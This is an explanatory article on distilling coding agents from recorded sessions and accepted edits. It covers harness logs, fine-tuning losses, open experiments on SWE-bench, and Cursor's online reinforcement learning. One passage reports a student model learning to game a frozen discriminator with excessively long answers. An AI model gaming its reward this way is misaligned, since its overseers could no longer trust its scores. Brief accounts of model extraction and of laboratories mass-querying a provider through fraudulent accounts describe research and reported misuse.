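# Training AI models on the recorded actions and accepted edits of AI coding tools

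## What coding tools record and how one model learns from another

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search a codebase, open files, run commands and change code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all offer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the surrounding program the harness. The harness assembles each prompt, carries out the model's tool calls (requests for actions such as opening a file or running a test) and passes the results back. It also keeps a log. The log of one session is called a trace, and it contains the instructions, the model's messages and tool calls, and whatever the tools returned.

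A trace from a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at a given time, is in effect a worked example of programming that another developer can use to train a second model. This is called distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a teacher model. Large collections of traces exist. *AgentLogs* (2026) collects 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, nearly all of them by GitHub's Copilot agent. *SWE-chat* (2026) adds almost 18,000 sessions with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other tools, from developers who opted into public logging. Companies that run coding tools can hold far more sessions.

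### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a login test fails once the server has been running for an hour, and a user asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. This scenario comes from *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, but the commands below are invented.

| Step | The model writes | The computer returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search | a search for `expired` across the repository | three matching lines, two of them in `auth.py` |
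| Read | a request to open `auth.py` | the text of the file |
| Test | `pytest tests/test_login.py` | one failure: the server rejected an expired credential |
| Edit | a new line in the retry code, `cred = refresh(cred)` | confirmation that the file changed |
| Test again | `pytest tests/test_login.py` | one test passed |
| Report | two sentences on what was wrong | nothing |

The *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* from Harbor, a framework for running agents, illustrates what the stored file looks like. Each step has fields for the model's message, its reasoning, its tool calls with their arguments, and the results. The format also has fields for the cost and the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. An optional field holds the log probability of every token the model produced. Harbor generates such files from Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini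 CLI, among others, and its documentation lists training as one of their purposes.

The table doesn't show whether the user kept the new line. A passing test is only weak evidence that they did, since they may rewrite the line later. An accepted edit is a change that the user keeps, commits or merges, and finding one requires comparing the agent's edits with the later code. *SWE-chat* makes this comparison possible by linking its records to commits and identifying who wrote each line.

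### Who sees what

The user's machine holds nearly all of the trace. Claude Code stores its transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default so that users can resume a session, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Any program with permission to read the transcript folder can read the trace.

The model provider receives most of the same text, because the model runs on the provider's servers and must process each result before choosing the next step. The search results, the contents of `auth.py` and the test failure are all sent to those servers, while files the agent never opens need not be sent. How long the provider keeps this text and whether it trains on it depend on the account. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' sessions for 30 days and trains generative models on them only if the customer opts in. Consumers who turn on the model-improvement setting allow Anthropic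 to train on their sessions and keep them for five years. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user chose.

Some tool makers sit between the user and the model provider. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that every request passes through Cursor's servers, where the company builds the final prompt, even if the user supplies a personal key for the model provider. Cursor then sends prompts and code context to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cursor does not train on the customer's data when Privacy Mode is on, but when it is off, the company may store prompts, code snippets and editor actions and train its own models on them. Editor actions can show whether the user accepted a suggested line, undid it or changed part of it, which the model provider learns only if a later request includes that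 information.

Only the provider has the model's raw reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, but Anthropic never returns the original text. The customer gets a summary or, by default on the newer models, an empty field, plus an encrypted copy to send back unchanged with the next request. A request to include the reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens, which can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, without showing them. A trace of the bug fix may therefore contain the edit and a one-line progress note, but none of the explanations that the model considered and rejected. OpenAI has tested how much a student model loses by training without the raw reasoning.

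Traces usually lack token probabilities too. At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token, which the trace records. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many interfaces to closed models do not expose these probabilities. The field for them in Harbor's format is therefore often empty.

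### Learning from text alone

Researchers were copying models through their answers before coding agents existed. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one that they also owned. They named the method distillation and credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version. A year later, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that an outsider could copy a model using only paid queries, which they called model extraction. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters. Amazon's prediction service returned a precise confidence value with each answer, so d + 1 queries gave enough equations to solve for all of them. The team tested the attack on models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied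 one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and a decision tree on the rival service BigML with 1,150 queries, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Withholding the confidence values only slowed the attack. With labels alone, the team still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, using up to 100 times as many queries.

Someone copying a frontier model aims to reproduce its abilities rather than its exact parameters, and can train on its text alone, much as someone copying a classifier can train on its labels alone. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used text this way for machine translation. They searched for the teacher model's most probable translation of each training sentence, then trained the student model on those translations as if they were ordinary training examples.

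Supervised fine-tuning on traces follows the same recipe. The developer lays out the session as one long row of tokens z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})$$

where A is the set of positions that the teacher wrote. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this loss on 30,395 demonstrations of tool use. Tool output stays in the context from which the student predicts the next token, but adds nothing to the sum; practitioners say that they mask it.

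In the bug fix, the loss includes everything in the table's middle column, but not the right-hand column or the user's request. For the edit, suppose that the student, given the session so far, assigns probability 0.9 to `auth.py` as the file to change and 0.1 to `refresh` as the function to call (treating each as one token). These add −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 to the loss, so training pushes harder on `refresh`, the token that contains the repair.

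Masking makes sense because the student will never have to generate the contents of `auth.py` or the output of a test, which the computer supplies. The drawback is what *ACC* (2026) calls a supervision blind spot, in which masked text affects learning only through the teacher's later tokens. If a clue in the first search result explains the edit three steps later, the student can learn the connection only from the edit.

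It may seem odd that predicting recorded tokens should pull a student towards the teacher in general, and not just towards these particular sessions. The reason is that each recorded token is a sample from the teacher's distribution. Write p(y) for the probability that the teacher writes token y in a given context, and q(y) for the student's. Averaged over many samples, the loss at that position is

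$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\log q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy, H(p), depends on the teacher alone, so training can lower only the second term. That term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) uses the same step to derive fine-tuning from distillation. Suppose the teacher refreshes the credential in 70% of samples and sends the user back to the login page in 30%. A student that splits evenly has an average loss of 0.69, and one that splits 90 to 10 has 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the student also splits 70 to 30.

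Real traces fit this argument only roughly. A data set may hold only one session per bug, which is a single sample from the teacher's distribution. Anthropic's newer models sample with a fixed setting that cuts off about the least likely 1% of the distribution. If the reasoning is removed, the student can at best learn the teacher's actions averaged over all the reasoning that might have preceded them. A developer who keeps only the sessions that ended in a passing test trains the student on what the teacher does when it succeeds, which is often a better target than everything the teacher does.

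With the teacher's probabilities, the student could learn the 70 to 30 split from one example of that position, but from text alone it sees only one answer each time and needs many similar sessions to estimate the split. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. They then removed every 3 from the examples used to transfer knowledge from the large network. After they adjusted a single bias value, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

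Fine-tuning on text alone also gives the student no correction on its own mistakes, because the traces cover only situations that the teacher got into. If the student opens the wrong file at the second step, its context is unlike any in the traces, and its next choice is more likely to be wrong too. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that the compounding error of plain imitation grows quadratically with the number of steps. The growth becomes linear if the expert labels the situations that the learner itself has reached, which makes a large difference in a session of fifty steps.

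Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tried to get such correction from text. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell answers by the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly. On chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning, 50.0 before any distillation and 51.7 for the teacher. The plainly fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that part of what it had learned was phrasing. The margins are small, and another language model assigned the scores. Chat answers are also much shorter than coding sessions, so the result is only suggestive for agents.

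### Four uses of a trace

A model trained to imitate a trace learns its wasted steps along with its solution, so a successful trace is not always a good one to train on. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two recorded runs that solved the same programming task, one in 36 steps and the other in 73 steps that included many interrupted commands. The team scored successful traces on how steadily the agent approached a solution, then fine-tuned copies of one model on 1,024 traces from the top of the ranking, the bottom or a random selection. The copies trained on the top-ranked traces solved more of SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of software problems.

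A trace can also be a source of tasks. Without the model's work, it still contains a request, a repository in its broken state and a test for whether the problem is fixed. A developer can train the student on this task and let it find its own solution, so that none of the teacher's tokens enter the training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), an account of mass querying by rival laboratories, lists generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning as one of the aims, alongside collecting answers for direct training.

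Traces can also help provide the scores needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training favours those that score higher. The bug fix comes with a test that passes or fails. The user's decision to keep or discard an edit is another signal, which Cursor uses for its own models. Chi and colleagues' discriminator also turns teacher text into a score, but the student can exploit it. When they froze the discriminator instead of updating it along with the student, the student learned within about 300 training steps to get high scores with excessively long answers.

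In the remaining use, the teacher grades the student's work. The student writes its own fix, and the developer sends it to the teacher, a frontier model, with a rubric and uses the grade as the reward. Anthropic reports such grading requests in traffic it attributes to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes these methods from fine-tuning on the teacher's demonstrations because the feedback is on what the current student writes. Live grading also requires continued access to the teacher. If the provider closes the account, the developer can still use the text, tasks and test results in archived traces, but the grading stops unless the developer has already trained a substitute grader on the old grades.

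### Permission, breach and theft

None of these techniques is improper in itself. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Distillation is permitted whenever the teacher model's owner agrees, whether through common ownership, a licence or a contract. Coding sessions complicate this because they contain material from two parties. A privacy setting covers the user's prompts and code, while the model provider's terms of service cover the model's output. A user who turns Privacy Mode off lets Cursor train on the session but cannot waive the conditions that Anthropic or OpenAI places on its models' output.

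A breach of terms occurs when somebody obtains output through the normal interface and then uses it in a way that the contract forbids. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms and of using fraudulent accounts, which would add deception to the breach. Theft means taking files that one was not authorized to access. Someone who steals a model's weights, which are its parameters, has the whole model, including its token probabilities and its reasoning, and does not need to train a student model. Stolen traces are only text, so the thief must still train a model on them, but they also contain users' source code. Writers in the field do not always keep breach and theft separate. Tramèr and colleagues use "stealing" in their title and Anthropic writes of "attacks", although in both cases the copying was done through the query interface.

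## Open experiments that trained smaller models on frontier coding sessions

Several research groups have trained smaller models on recorded sessions of frontier coding agents and published the recordings, the trained models and their scores. These experiments are the clearest measurements of how much a model can learn from such recordings.

Most of these experiments report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 popular Python projects. The model writes a patch, which solves the issue if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks. Scores depend so much on the set-up that old ones are useful mainly for comparing models within one study. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) measured one student model at 49.5% when it could read about 32,000 tokens of a session at once, and at 54.2% with twice that. When they repeated a run with a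 different random seed, the score also moved by about a point. They advise scepticism about gains below two or three points that rest on only three runs.

### From broken code to a trained student

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, built the pipeline that most later work follows or simplifies. It has five steps.

1. Build tasks with tests. The team installed 128 Python projects and then broke them on purpose. A language model rewrote functions badly, a script deleted conditions or swapped operators, and another procedure undid past fixes. They kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail, which left about 50,000 tasks, and a language model wrote the bug reports.
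2. Run the teacher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks in SWE-agent, an open harness, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt.
3. Keep the runs that pass. That was 36% of them. The team then allowed at most three runs per task, because tasks that the teacher solves again and again made students worse. This left 5,016 traces.
4. Fine-tune the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to predict the teacher's tokens.
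5. Evaluate the student in the same harness on SWE-bench Verified, whose 12 projects the team had kept out of the training data.

The student solved 40.2% of the issues, compared with 6.8% before training and 58.2% for its teacher.

Its predecessor, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used real issues instead of planted bugs. The team spent about 200 hours getting 2,438 tasks from 11 projects to run. Training on 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the same 32-billion-parameter student's score from 7.0% to 20.6%. Yang and colleagues avoided most of that manual work by planting bugs in code that already ran, and needed only about 20 hours to produce twenty times as many tasks.

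Work in 2026 has mostly moved to open-weight teachers, which are cheaper to run and show their full reasoning. Shen and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities, also dropped the tests, so their method works on any repository, with or without a test suite. They point the teacher to a randomly chosen function and tell it vaguely that there is a bug of a certain type nearby, whether or not there is one. The teacher makes a change and writes it up as a request. In another run, it gets only the request and tries to reproduce the change. The score for that run is the share of the original patch's lines that appear in the new patch.

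Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, wanted to train an agent that was good at more than fixing Python issues. They ran over 100 trials on small student models to choose each part of their recipe. The final data set mixes software issues with questions people had asked online about Linux or a cryptocurrency platform, and the team kept only traces of at least five turns.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Traces and filter | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Reported cost |
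|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 that passed tests | 7.0% → 20.6% | about 200 hours of manual work on the tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 that passed tests, at most three per task | 6.8% → 40.2% | $1,360 for the tasks, plus the teacher's runs |
| Shen and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B | about 25,000, not filtered for correctness | 24.4% → 49.5% | $2,000 to pass earlier fully open models |
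| Raoof and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 of at least five turns | 29.1% → 54.0% | 160 GPU-hours for each 10,000-trace trial on a small student |

The two untrained scores for Qwen3-32B differ by almost five points, which is a good reason not to compare the rows with one another. Within each row, the gain is far larger than the noise. Shen and colleagues estimate that a SWE-smith trace costs about $0.52, including the bug report, so a small university group could afford a data set of a few thousand traces.

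### More traces or more kinds of task

At small scale, more traces help even if they repeat the same tasks. Pan and colleagues found no sign that gains were leveling off at 491 traces, and training on their full set, which included repeated runs of the same tasks, worked better than training on one run for each of 294 tasks. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student model gains more from additional traces than a 7-billion-parameter one.

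The variety of repositories also matters. Yang and colleagues held the number of traces at 700 and drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. The student's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so each doubling added about the same amount.

When Raoof and colleagues ran the teacher more times on the same task descriptions, scores did not reliably improve between about 32,000 and 100,000 traces. They then had a language model rewrite 997 of the cryptocurrency questions into more than 21,000 versions, and scores kept rising on all three of their main benchmarks. This is a little surprising, since the rewriting added no new underlying problems.

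Adding more sources of tasks was less useful. On a 100-issue sample of SWE-bench Verified, a student trained on the best four sources solved 45.3%, compared with 49.0% for the best eight and only 40.3% for the best sixteen. The sources varied widely in quality. The team tried 95 of them on an 8-billion-parameter student, which solved 32.3% of the same sample when trained on the top-ranked source and none when trained on the bottom-ranked one. I think a more varied mix helps only if the new sources are about as good as those already in it.

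### What failed runs are worth

Yang and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of their runs, even though a failed run costs as much as a successful one. It isn't clear that they needed to. Shen and colleagues trained student models on up to 7,400 runs, varying the minimum score for reproducing the original change. The models did about equally well whether the runs had reproduced all of the change or had not been checked. The difference was close to statistical significance (p = 0.066), so a small effect is still possible. *SWE-Trail* (2026) likewise trains on all 1,500 of its traces, five for each of 300 issues, whether or not they solved the issue.

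*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from unfiltered runs. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning and 54.8% after fine-tuning on runs by a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 5,000 tasks. It also scored lower on two other benchmarks. The team did not try training on passing runs alone, so the failed runs may not have caused the drop. They suspect that imitating another model's sessions disturbed a student that was already well trained.

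The two results are consistent if a weak student mainly needs to learn how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which it can learn as well from a failed run as from a successful one. Shen and colleagues suggest that the correctness of the runs may start to matter once a student has those skills. Their student started at 24.4%, less than half the score of He and colleagues' student.

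Failures can also show where the teacher model needs help. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) had their teacher, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi-K2.6, attempt 2,401 of Pan and colleagues' tasks five times each. It never solved 832 of them. For each of these, an agent studied the failed runs alongside the correct fix and wrote general advice on how to investigate such a problem. Another model rejected any advice that revealed the fix. With the advice in its prompt, the teacher solved over 26% of the tasks it had never solved before. The team deleted the advice from the traces before training.

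Adding these extra traces to the original passing runs raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 66.2%. Giving the teacher five more attempts without advice brought the student to 63.0%. Hints about the particular bug rescued more runs than the general advice did, but the student reached only 63.8%, so the number of rescued runs is a poor guide to their value for training. The method needs the correct fix, which an ordinary user's session may never contain.

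Pan and colleagues also trained a second model on equal numbers of successful and failed runs to tell the two apart. When this model picked the best of 16 attempts by their student, the score rose from 20.6% to 32.0%.

### Style or ability

The best-known objection to this approach predates coding agents. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and got better at following instructions, but fell well short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers comparing the answers had trouble seeing the gap. The paper concludes that a developer without a strong base model gains little by imitating another developer's model.

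Tests don't measure style, so a change in style can't explain the rise from 6.8% to 40.2%, but the rise could still reflect something narrower than programming ability. Pan and colleagues also tested their student model on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, in two harnesses. Before training, it solved 3.0% of the issues in OpenHands, which leaves every decision to the model, and 19.0% in Moatless Tools, which leads the model through fixed stages. Fine-tuning raised the OpenHands score to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score in Moatless Tools. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how to work without that guidance.

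In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether publicly released models trained on issue-fixing traces, including those from SWE-smith, had also improved at other coding tasks. The models had to write a function from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one in Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. They generally did no better than the models they were trained from, either on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. This is good evidence that the traces did not make the models better at writing code in a single attempt. However, the models had no tools in these tests, so they could not search, run anything or recover from a mistake, which is most of what a trace demonstrates.

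Raoof and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They held back five benchmarks until their recipe was final. On Aider Polyglot, the closest of the five to plain code writing, their student improved only from 28.9% to 32.4%. It improved from 9.3% to 44.0% on a set of financial research tasks and from 6.8% to 47.8% on tasks with medical records, although the training data came from neither field. The objection therefore seems largely right about knowledge and about writing code in one go, but it is wrong about an agent's working method. Traces do transfer that method, and it is a large part of the ability to complete a thirty-step task.

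The student seems to need the teacher's reasoning to learn that method. Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 traces and left only the tool calls. The student trained on these traces scored 23.0%, compared with 41.0% when the reasoning was included. This was no better than the untrained model, which scored 24.4%. They ran the version without reasoning only once, but the 18-point gap is far larger than the noise.

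Missing reasoning may also explain a surprising result from Raoof and colleagues, who trained a separate 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 traces from each of five teacher models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five, but its student did worst, solving 21.7% of the SWE-bench sample. Students of the open-weight models GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 solved 28.0% and 33.3%. OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning, so the GPT-5.3-Codex traces may have contained too little of it. Closed models can still be useful teachers. Shen and colleagues' student, trained on 5,319 traces from Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 48.5% at the longer context limit.

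### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Fine-tuning on traces can also prepare a student for reinforcement learning, where the training signal comes from tests rather than a teacher. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 traces, after which it solved 23.7% of the SWE-bench sample. Reinforcement learning on about 5,000 further tasks raised that to 35.7%. Without the traces, the model solved 1.0% after reinforcement learning, presumably because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from.

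The most effective tasks were short programming-contest problems with no repository to explore. The resulting student averaged 27.9% across seven benchmarks, about the same as one trained on 100,000 traces without reinforcement learning (27.4%). A developer who can build tasks with tests may therefore need far fewer traces from the teacher.

Larger students do not always need reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) lists two 32-billion-parameter models from 2026. OpenSWE scored 62.4% with fine-tuning alone and SWE-Master scored 61.4% with reinforcement learning added, though they ran in different harnesses. Reinforcement learning looks stronger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. *Tmax* (2026), from Ai2 and the University of Washington, reports 33% with a 9-billion-parameter model, while Raoof and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student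 scored 26.2%. Part of the smaller model's lead may come from a newer base model.

He and colleagues tested a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. The student attempts the task, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where the teacher would have acted differently. For the student that plain imitation had harmed, this raised the score from 57.9% to between 60.5% and 61.7%, depending on the loss function. In a version that uses less compute, the teacher scores one fixed batch of the student's runs, and training can then continue without the teacher. Both versions require the teacher's token probabilities, which ordinary traces from closed models lack.

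### Whether students pass their teachers

On the full benchmark, the student models in these experiments score below their teachers. Yang and colleagues' student trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 18 points, and Shen and colleagues' trails GLM-4.6 by 11. A student that learned from the smaller GLM-4.5-Air comes within four points of its teacher.

The exception is a student that specialises in one project. Shen and colleagues trained a separate student for each of three projects, using 8,000 traces from that project's repository, at a cost of about $1,300 per project. The student solved 52.2% of Django issues, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. On SymPy, a mathematics library, the student solved 51.1% and the teacher 48.9%. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the student solved only 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%. The student's two leads are within the noise, and the team has low confidence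 in them. A specialised student could plausibly outperform its teacher, because its weights already encode the project's conventions, while the teacher must read them afresh each time. The result matters particularly for companies, because most of their recorded sessions come from their own repositories.

### Unfamiliar tools and long sessions

A student model learns the exact format of its teacher's tool calls, including punctuation. Shen and colleagues warn that their model can fall into loops if the format of a directory listing, or even the whitespace, differs from the training data. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured the loss in performance by moving students between harnesses. The three students below all started from Qwen3-32B, and the figures are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

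| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 (in SWE-agent) | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a student to the conventions of one harness, especially its way of planning. The drops are real, but the table also indicates that a good part of what the students learned carries over. In the last three columns, the students beat the untrained model in eight of nine cases, often by a wide margin. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which could not parse most of the model's tool calls. A translation layer might fix this formatting problem.

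Training on several formats may help. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports steady results for that model across harnesses and links them to the variety of tools in its training data. But Nex-N1 also learned from several formats and still fell to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues had some success with a different approach. They collected 576 passing Claude Code runs in which GLM-4.7 wrote a plan before it acted, and a student model trained on these runs improved in other harnesses too.

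Student models can also get stuck repeating themselves in long sessions. Yang and colleagues' student repeated the same kind of command at least ten times in a row in more than a quarter of its runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in fewer than 4%. Runs with such a streak failed 89% of the time. Over half of the student's failures ended at the limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any source code. One would expect this from a student that has never seen its teacher recover from the student's own mistakes.

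The length of the training examples also matters. About a quarter of the traces in both SWE-smith and a comparable SERA set exceed 32,000 tokens, the limit for a training example in Shen and colleagues' work. They got better results by cutting off the last few steps of slightly longer traces than by using only traces that fit, perhaps because longer traces come from harder tasks. Raoof and colleagues also found that dropping the shortest traces helped, even with the same total number of training tokens. Still, Yang and colleagues' student needed only about 25 steps for a typical issue that it solved, so these scores are weak evidence of how well such models would handle work that takes hundreds of steps.

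### Session logs that developers publish

All of these experiments got their traces by running a teacher model on prepared tasks. Developers also publish sessions from their ordinary work, sometimes as a by-product of using a tool that saves chat histories in the project folder. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that a GitHub search for files exported by one such tool, SpecStory, found 14,789 sessions in 1,441 repositories. Its analysis also includes 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*.

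Logs of real coding sessions are more varied than prepared tasks. *AgentLogs* covers 363,624 tasks that developers wanted done, in over 300 times as many repositories as SWE-smith. The logs also include the corrections users made along the way, which no experiment with a planted bug can provide.

However, they are harder to train on. Few come with a test that shows whether the agent succeeded, although Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a weak student could learn from them anyway. Logs from closed models lack the raw reasoning. The samples are also skewed. *AgentLogs* points out that *SWE-chat* leans towards successful sessions, because developers must commit their logs along with their code, and nearly all of the sessions in *AgentLogs* come from Copilot. Some collections remove the most useful parts before release. TraceLab removes the prompts, the tool inputs and the agent's output,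 which leaves a record of how people use agents but almost nothing for a student to imitate. The model provider's terms also still apply to a session that a developer makes public.

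## Cursor's models and the edits users accept

Published sessions rarely include a test of the agent's work, but a company that runs a coding tool can judge that work by what the user did next. Cursor has used this signal to train Tab, which completes code as the user types, and Composer, its family of coding agents. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14, 2026. In late November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the editor is now called Grok Build.

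### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the user's next change and may display it, and the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Each displayed suggestion leaves a record of the code at that moment, the proposed change, and whether the user accepted it.

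Cursor wanted to use these records to reduce distracting suggestions. Sometimes no model could know what the user is about to type, and it is best to show nothing. GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter for this, which the programmer Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered in 2022. The filter was a logistic regression that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself to avoid making distracting suggestions.

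The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give is +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is better than nothing only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The threshold is a free choice. A reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives p − t, so a developer who wanted to show only suggestions with at least an even chance would use +0.5 and −0.5.

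Taken literally, this reward would favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time would get a higher reward than a ten-line function they accept 40% of the time. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there, but the company has not given the formula.

What should count as a rejection is also unclear. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method, built on the open-source coding tool Continue. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If someone reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it, it has already been counted as a rejection for training.

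To turn rewards into changes in the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the model, with parameters θ, makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R for the reward. The average reward J then changes with the parameters as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning also uses the second factor, to make a recorded token more likely. Here the reward scales that factor, so accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

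The formula holds only if the current model made the suggestions. After each update, the existing records come from an older version, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to users and collect fresh records. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The number of rejected suggestions fell, by about 30% if the old acceptance rate was 30%. Users would certainly notice that, but it mostly shows that Tab learned when not to make a suggestion. It is unclear whether Tab also learned to write better code, because these figures don't account for the length or difficulty of the suggestions.

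### From a key press to an agent's work

Composer edits several files over many steps, so a single key press can't show whether its work was good. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended the method to Composer 1.5 in March 2026. Software on the user's machine records how the user responds. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts the responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, runs the new version through its test suites to catch regressions, and releases it.

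Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The share of agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Testing on live users is a good design, but Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the sample sizes or how long an edit had to persist. If 80 of every 100 edits had persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. The gains are modest, which fits the team's description of the signal as noisy and requiring large batches.

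Most of Composer's training happens in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor first continued its pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in copies of the Cursor environment, with the same tools the released model would have. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, with smaller rewards for qualities such as coding style and communication.

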